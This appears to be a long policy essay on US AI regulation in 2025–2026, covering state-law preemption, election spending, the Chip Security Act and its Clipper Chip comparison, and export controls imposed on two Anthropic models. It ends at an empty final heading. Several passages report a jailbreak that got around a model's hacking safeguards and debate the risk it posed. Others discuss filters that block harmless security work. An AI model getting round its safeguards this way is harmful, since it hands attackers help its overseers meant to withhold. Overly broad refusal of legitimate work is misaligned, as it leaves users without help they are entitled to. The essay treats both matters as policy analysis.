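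The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft bill Blackburn published in March 2026, shows how far the overlap extends. According to the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, it would create a federal testing programme for dangerous AI systems and have officials develop certification and licensing procedures, which some safety researchers have wanted for years. It would also repeal Section 230, which EFF regards as one of the foundations of free speech online. Cato and the Competitive Enterprise Institute called the draft heavy-handed. Safety researchers who like the testing and licensing provisions therefore have to weigh them against the repeal of Section 230, and civil liberties groups are unlikely to excuse support for the bill.

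### The executive order and the courts

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, as *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November. One leader suggested adding a ban on state AI regulation to the annual defence bill, according to *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier, 2025). Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who took part in the encryption disputes of the 1990s, attributed the campaign to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". He noted that it threatened laws in Republican Utah and Texas as well as in California.

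When Congress again failed to act, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would leave states free to protect children.

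None of this cancelled a state law. Under the Constitution, a federal statute overrides a conflicting state one, but an executive order only instructs the president's own officials. An agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it the power to. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested each federal step on these grounds, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. In practice, the order put pressure on states through the threat of lawsuits and lost money.

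Colorado was the main target. According to the order, the state's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that disadvantage protected groups, might force AI models to give false answers. Musk's company xAI sued over the law in April 2026. In May the state repealed it and replaced it with a new Act that takes effect in January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). Two months later the Trump administration was still citing the repealed law in a proposal against state AI rules (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). Either side can cite the repeal as support. Pressure from Washington and xAI may have hastened it, but Colorado's politicians had doubted the law since the day Polis signed it, and they replaced it without any act of Congress.

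xAI has also used the First Amendment against other states, with little success so far. It challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that produce fake nude images of people, which carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. In September a judge refused to suspend the law, mostly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage before suing, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records, so the refusal says little about the constitutional question. In California, a court declined to block a law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data, and xAI has appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

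Other states kept legislating. Since October 2026, for example, Connecticut has required employers who announce mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

### From an empty moratorium to a federal bargain

By the spring of 2026, some sympathetic observers thought the accelerationists had the wrong strategy. Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, called a ban on state laws without a federal law to replace them "empty" preemption. He argued that it could delay regulation but gave its supporters no influence over the rules that would eventually come. He thought that after a serious accident, frightened moderates would look for a ready-made policy, and the accelerationists would not have written one.

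Free-market groups welcomed the legislative framework that the White House published in March. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance objected only to details such as grants to help small businesses adopt AI.

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more balanced draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft is 269 pages long and includes audits of the leading companies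 twice a year.

The bipartisan draft was the compromise that the argument about national products supports, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that in July the sponsors moved the section on advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer and include independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). SB 53 does not require independent audits, so on this point a Republican's federal bill was stricter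 than the state law it would override. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor.

### The money and the midterms

Leading the Future, the largest campaign network on the accelerationist side, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on an election but may not give money to candidates. Leicht explains that the network hoped to copy the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had defeated a few critics so visibly that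 other politicians became afraid to oppose the industry.

Its main opponent was Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and supports candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates friendly to the industry. Guardrails Alliance drew support from teachers' unions and employees of AI companies.

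The industry's critics ended up spending more. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November: $27.9 million from the accelerationist side and $44.4 million from its opponents. Stan cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million. One leading AI company paid for much of the campaign for regulation, and the president of another helped pay for the campaign against it, so this was not a fight between the AI industry and the public.

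The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result gave politicians little reason to think that supporting regulation was dangerous.

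In the November elections, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whom it supported with $4.8 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network's candidates also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina, and its wins were mostly in safe seats. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who was elected to Congress. The Republicans it backed mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, the reverse of what people might expect, and the Democrat won.

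The results are weaker evidence about AI than either side would like, because a candidate's party predicts them better than the source of the money does. Gage reports that the two smaller groups defeated all 11 of their targets, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so there were ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won more than 40 House seats from the party. Local votes on data centres are better evidence of public feeling because they carried no party labels, and voters went against the industry in 40 of 41.

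The election changed who will write the federal law. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and less preemption, though Trump would still have to sign it. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says her party cannot wait until the 2028 presidential election. But Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think the pressure to deliver is likely to divide Democrats. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election in any case.

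### The charge of regulatory capture

Later in November Amodei published a plan for such a law in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

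David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, for example with rules that keep out competitors. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the idea in 1971, and free-market libertarians have used it ever since.

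Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025. Amodei replied at the time that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies from its main requirements.

Exempting small companies is a good answer to the usual form of the charge that regulation protects large ones. Suppose that audits and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year. That would be 20 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.1 per cent for one that earns $10 billion, so the rule would protect the larger company unless it exempted the smaller one from paying.

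The answer works less well for the November plan. Once officials can forbid a training run, a company with good connections in Washington has an advantage over one without them, and an exemption for small firms doesn't help a challenger that has grown large enough to compete. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Suspicion is reasonable when an industry's leaders agree that everyone should slow down, even if they are sincere. But the waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. If it applied equally to every American laboratory, it would not change their ranking, and it would slow all of them relative to Chinese rivals.

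Sacks is open to a similar charge. Irwin and colleagues found that executives of his venture capital firm are directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group. Investors in AI companies stood to gain from a moratorium that freed those companies from state law. Nearly everyone arguing in this debate has a financial interest, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully.

People outside Sacks's side also worry about regulatory capture. EFF raised this concern against SB 1047, but it still opposes voiding the states' AI laws.

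## Location checks on AI chips and the Clipper Chip comparison

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, deals with the chips that run AI models, while the state and federal laws in the preemption fight mostly regulate what companies do with the models. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around them. The bill would ensure that exporters can show where their chips have gone. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, has compared proposals for built-in controls to the Clipper Chip, the US government's 1993 encryption device.

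The theory that May and Hughes worked out for software doesn't fit advanced AI chips, because people can't copy chips for almost nothing, as they can software. Only a few factories make these chips, each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and training a leading model takes many thousands of them. Many AI safety researchers therefore think chips are the most practical place to enforce AI rules.

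### How the Clipper Chip worked

The White House announced the Clipper Chip on 16 April 1993. AT&T had been planning to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls, and officials feared that criminals would use such devices to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the chip to encrypt calls strongly but let the government decrypt them through key escrow, in which copies of the encryption keys are held for the government to obtain.

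Each Clipper Chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to a division of the Treasury, so that neither could use it alone. When two people began a call, their phones agreed on a temporary key for the conversation. Each chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the conversation's key, encrypted with the chip's own key, as well as the serial number and a 16-bit checksum that let the other chip recognise a faulty block. The chip encrypted the whole block with another key, which all Clipper Chips shared and which was available to law enforcement. Officers with legal authority for a wiretap could decrypt the block, read the serial number, collect the two parts of the chip's key from the agencies and recover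 the conversation's key.

A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call unless it received a block with a valid checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a way around this. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 passes. Blaze generated random blocks until the device accepted one, which took 42 minutes on average at about 38 milliseconds per attempt. That was too slow for most phone calls but quick enough for email. The accepted block contained nonsense, so police could not use it to decrypt messages protected by the NSA's strong encryption.

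EFF, the ACLU and the cypherpunks opposed the Clipper Chip because the government would hold keys to private conversations, and computer companies expected foreign customers to refuse equipment that American officials could tap. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gathered tens of thousands of signatures against the plan, and the conservative columnist William Safire attacked it in the *New York Times*. Outside experts could not properly examine the encryption algorithm because the NSA kept it classified until 1998.

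The government made the Clipper Chip a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. Hardly anyone outside government bought it, since free programs such as PGP offered strong encryption without escrow, and by 1996 the plan had failed. Officials turned to "key recovery" and kept their restrictions on encryption exports.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

As first introduced in the U.S. Congress, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip it covered. Later versions allow more time and flexibility. In June 2026 the bill's House sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have Commerce first study the options and report to Congress, and would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for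 advanced data-centre chips sent abroad.

The mechanism could be a periodic site inspection, a statement from a reliable company that it still controls its chips, a signal-based check, or another method that Commerce considers dependable. Consumer chips and chips inside the United States would be exempt. Commerce could waive the rules if they put American firms at an undue disadvantage against foreign chipmakers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the earlier committee version would require ten more government employees and cost the government $12 million through 2031.

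This flexibility makes the bill easier to comply with but also easier to evade. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can have the right chips in the room.

### Finding a chip from a signal's delay

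A signal-based check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. If the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than

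*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. The division by two allows for the journey in each direction.

Suppose a company has a licence to use a chip in Singapore, and a server there receives the chip's reply after 6 milliseconds. The chip is at most 300,000 × 0.006 / 2 = 900 kilometres from the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't there or on the Chinese mainland. It is probably much closer than 900 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and the chip needs some time to compute its signature.

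A smuggler can only add delay, so no network trick will make a chip in Shenzhen reply as quickly as one in Singapore. A slow reply is much less informative. A 20-millisecond reply would show only that the chip was within 3,000 kilometres of the server, a range that includes part of China, and the delay might just come from a congested connection. Precision therefore depends on nearby servers. Placing a chip within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of a single server over fibre would require a reply in about 0.8 milliseconds, though overlapping measurements from several servers can narrow the area further.

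The check also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and installs it in another device near the server. A chip that never goes online sends no reply. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that signal-based checks backed by physical inspections are the best available method. Its researchers expect the checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but they think the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention in the debate. They recommend that an independent, government-certified organisation run the servers. This would avoid the conflict of interest a chipmaker might have in reporting its own customers.

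### Nvidia's argument and the reply

In May 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track AI chips and stop them from booting without a proper licence. That summer Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip it sold to China. Days later, in August, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers, and American computer companies had similar concerns about foreign customers in 1993.

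Nvidia argued that a kill switch built into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so an attacker who took control of the switch could do enormous damage. Nvidia compared the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake. It cited the Clipper Chip as a historical example of a device whose central weakness undermined users' confidence.

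Nvidia is right that the Clipper Chip put a central weakness into every device, since anyone who obtained the escrowed keys could listen to the calls. Its description of the technical flaws is less accurate. It mentions flaws that might allow "malicious parties" to tamper with the system, but the flaw Blaze discovered helped users escape government surveillance and gave eavesdroppers no new way to listen to calls. A 1997 report by Blaze, Bruce Schneier and nine other specialists supports Nvidia's point better. It warned that large stores of escrowed keys would attract corrupt insiders and thieves.

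The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had also sponsored SB 1047, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that location checks are neither backdoors nor surveillance. It rejects the Clipper comparison for several reasons. A software update can add a location check to existing chips, whereas the Clipper Chip needed special hardware. The check cannot see what a chip is computing, while Clipper let officials read private communications. Chip companies would also run the checks openly, unlike the Clipper programme, which used a secret algorithm. The Action Fund also cites Nvidia's own concession that software features "controlled by the user" are not hardware backdoors.

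This is mostly right about the technology, but a user who might be a smuggler can't have full control of a check designed to catch smugglers. The owner might be able to switch off the check without stopping the chip, but the final rule may require someone to tell the Commerce Department that the check has failed.

The Action Fund also overstates the legal protection. It says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the relevant clause in Huizenga's text provides only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that would hinder a chip's function. The clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact, and a later official might try to use them. The promise that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem is also weaker than it sounds, because the same text lets Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and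 current user, and demand the information needed for it. That record would be far less intimate than a recorded phone call, but it would still be a government register of data-centre equipment and its owners.

### Chips that need permission to run

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not whether its owner is predicting the weather or training a dangerous model. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed stronger hardware controls, mainly so that governments could check one another's compliance with an agreement to limit AI. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check whether a developer had broken the limits. A 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, examined "offline licensing", under which a chip does a set amount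 of computing and then stops until it receives a new signed licence. Buterin's proposed pause button is a related idea in which international bodies would supply the signatures.

These controls would do much more than a location check, and they are much closer to what Nvidia attacked.

| | Clipper Chip | Signal-based location check | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret | Two government agencies, each with part of every chip's key | Each chip, which signs its own replies | Whoever issues licences |
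| What it reveals | The contents of calls | Roughly where the chip is and, with a register, who has it | Possibly nothing, unless the licence depends on how the owner uses the chip |
| Whether anyone can disable the device | Not remotely, though a chip would not decrypt without a valid access block | No | Yes, by withholding a licence |
| Who could abuse it | Officials, or a thief with both parts of a key | Whoever runs the servers or keeps the register; a smuggler with a stolen chip key | The issuer, or anyone who steals its key or blocks its messages |

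The Clipper comparison fits the operating licence fairly well but the location check poorly. A licence doesn't expose anyone's conversations, but it concentrates power as Clipper did, because one stolen or misused key affects every chip that depends on it. A fault at the issuer could also stop innocent users' work. Safety researchers who want the power to halt a dangerous training run have to accept some of this risk, though they can reduce it by dividing authority among several issuers.

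All three designs make a device serve someone other than its owner. Critics can reasonably worry that the first such requirement makes the next one easier to impose. The Clipper Chip's history supports this worry, since documents that EPIC obtained in 1995 showed that the FBI had privately concluded the scheme would work only if Congress made government-approved encryption compulsory. For AI chips, the evidence is public. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that a draft of the bill put off more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, pending further study. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster, a sponsor of the current bill, told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce stricter legislation in the new year. It would require a licence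 to operate an advanced chip, and the chip could not connect until someone had verified it.

EFF's 2024 letter on SB 1047 concerned a different bill, but it suggests how civil liberties groups might judge these ideas. EFF's objection to the customer records that cloud companies would have kept applies with some force to Commerce's proposed register. Its fear of official shutdowns applies directly to an operating licence, but not to a location check. EFF's complaint about the Clipper Chip was that officials could read private messages, which none of the current proposals for locating chips would allow.

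### Nvidia's optional software

Nvidia has since built something similar to what the bill's supporters want. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers can install to monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America, the data could indicate which country a chip is in, although Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The software is useful to honest companies that want to keep track of their equipment, but smugglers won't install it.

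The software weakens the industry's claim that location checks may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this," but he has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed the remark. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that engineers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. The industry has a better argument about scale, because a method that works on a few machines with cooperative operators may produce many false alarms across millions.

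The Action Fund suspects that chipmakers have a simpler motive, since they profit from every sale wherever the chip ends up. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. CSET's researchers say the smuggling is indisputable but nobody knows its exact size. Location checks might also help honest exporters, since under Huizenga's text Commerce would consider looser export rules for chips that have them.

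### The bill in December 2026

The alliance behind the bill is very different from the one that defeated the Clipper Chip. It combines safety advocates with members of both parties who want to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the bill's approval on 26 March. In it, the chairman, Brian Mast, spoke of winning an "AI Arms Race" and did not mention losing control of AI. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0. National security explains this support better than a change of mind about government control of computers.

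Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-July the Senate version was likely to include it, along with two other bills on chip exports, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for such measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

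On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would introduce new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. The bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. A location check can't enforce that rule, because a chip can respond promptly from the right building in Singapore while a company in China rents it over the internet.

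## Export controls on encryption and on Claude models

In the 1990s, the US government relied mainly on export law to restrict strong encryption, and it continued to do so for several years after abandoning the Clipper Chip. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law against two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, shut both down worldwide, and EFF responded with an argument it had first made in court in 1995.

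### Encryption as a munition

For much of the twentieth century, the main users of strong encryption were armies, diplomats and spies, so the United States put it on the Munitions List, the State Department's register of weapons and military equipment. Anyone who wanted to send encryption software abroad needed the kind of licence an arms dealer needs. Posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

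Companies could easily get export permission only for weak versions. The usual limit was a 40-bit key, which has 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found the key to a message from Netscape's export browser in eight days by dividing the search among about 120 workstations. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit keys in the American version had 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many possible values.

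In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Philip Karn export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several encryption programs, but it classed a disk containing the same code as a munition. Anyone abroad who had the book could type in the programs by hand.

### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, which condense a message into a short fingerprint. He wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and the department told him he would need a licence. He sued in 1995 with EFF's backing. The Clinton administration moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's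 control list at the end of 1996 but still required licences, so the case continued.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, which computers run. It held that encryption source code was expression because cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. It offered no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code a tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. Another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, revisited the ruling's reasoning in February 2026.

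Later that year, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it binds no court. In January 2000 the Commerce Department began letting people publish encryption source code online if they told the government where it was, and the rehearing never took place. The change gave Bernstein most of what he wanted, but his lawsuit was one cause among several. Computer companies had also lobbied hard for the change because they were losing foreign sales.

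Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won the broader and more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, and compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court did not strike down the export rules, but told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny to them. That standard lets the government restrict speech to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, as long as it doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

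*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) showed how much regulation that test allows. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, which a 1998 copyright law forbade. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers speak to each other through code, even object code, but held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech. It upheld the law because the law applied to Corley's program on the basis of what the program could make a computer do.

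The Third Circuit has now narrowed the principle further, in a case about files for 3D-printing plastic guns. New Jersey makes it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed manufacturers. The court rejected the comparison with a musical score, because a score can't carry out a purely practical task just by existing. It held that anyone who invokes the First Amendment must first show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. It reasoned that laws against spreading ransomware would otherwise be constitutionally suspect.

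The publishers of the gun files have asked the Supreme Court to restore the Sixth Circuit's approach. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that judges should consider what code does only when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Under the Third Circuit's rule, by contrast, the publisher may lose before the state has to justify the restriction. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

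The slogan "code is speech" fairly summarizes *Junger*, but not American law as a whole. Courts have mostly agreed that code can be speech, yet they have been much more willing to let governments regulate its effects than the slogan suggests.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use its models for cyber defence. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government before new models are released.

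At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government letter telling it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for everyone.

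The Commerce Department imposed these controls through an "is-informed" letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). EFF attributes them to an executive order, but the order Trump signed on 2 June imposed none. The department uses such letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it found no precedent for one covering every foreigner in the world.

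Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that military intelligence services in certain countries might use. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relays a Reuters report that the letter mentioned the risk of such use, with China and Russia as examples. That risk might justify keeping the models from Chinese intelligence services, but it hardly explains why the ban also covers Canadians.

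The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. David Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) describes both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. The order also came during Anthropic's separate legal fight with the Pentagon, which led some observers to suspect a political motive.

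The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Fortune (2026) put their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable, which had been on sale for three days before the order, returned the next day after more than two weeks off the market.

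Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, the company dropped the case once access returned. As a result, no court ruled on the order.

### How dangerous the models were

On 18 June Noble and McSherry set out EFF's objections. They argued that earlier language models could already find and exploit software flaws, that Anthropic's rivals were closing any remaining gap, and that nothing about Mythos was "so uniquely dangerous" that it justified exceptional controls. They also blamed Anthropic for adding to public anxiety by initially saying Mythos was too dangerous to release.

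Security experts had reached a similar view within days of the order. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter urging the administration to reverse it. By the evening of Sunday 14 June, more than 40 people had signed, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media soon counted more than 100. The signatories wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", since OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi could do what had alarmed the White House.

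Anthropic later tested this claim and described the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight of the other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the result matches what the letter's signatories said, and outsiders can repeat the comparison because most of the models are public.

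The Amazon jailbreak posed almost no marginal risk, in the sense used in the argument over SB 1047, because people could already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to score jailbreaks partly by whether the same help is available elsewhere. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack a jailbreak makes possible, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can discover it.

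EFF's post claims that neither Fable nor Mythos 5 was uniquely dangerous. This is convincing for Fable with its safeguards on, but much less so for Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. This could be the hype that Noble and McSherry complain about, but Stamos, who was campaigning against the controls, also distinguished Mythos 5 from Fable. He told Axios that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, and that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug.

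Schneier, whose textbook the State Department had once cleared for export, thought the advantage would be brief. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026) quotes his estimate that other leading models were no more than a few months behind and open-source models less than a year. But a few months can still matter in computer security. Project Glasswing is based on the idea that defenders who get a model first can fix their software before attackers have equally good tools. The order of 12 June took Mythos 5 away from those defenders.

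The letter's signatories probably overstated what defenders lost with Fable itself. They also joked about how strict its safeguards were, and a model that refuses much ordinary security work is little help to security teams. Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anything that slipped through in a small failure would also be harmless. To satisfy the government, it trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

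Nationality was a poor measure of the danger. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable while a hospital in Toronto lost access. Rozenshtein points out that a strict control might also have locked out foreign researchers at Anthropic who were needed to fix the problem. A ban on foreign customers would not have prevented that summer's break-ins, which happened during AI companies' own tests.

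### Whether the government should have such a power

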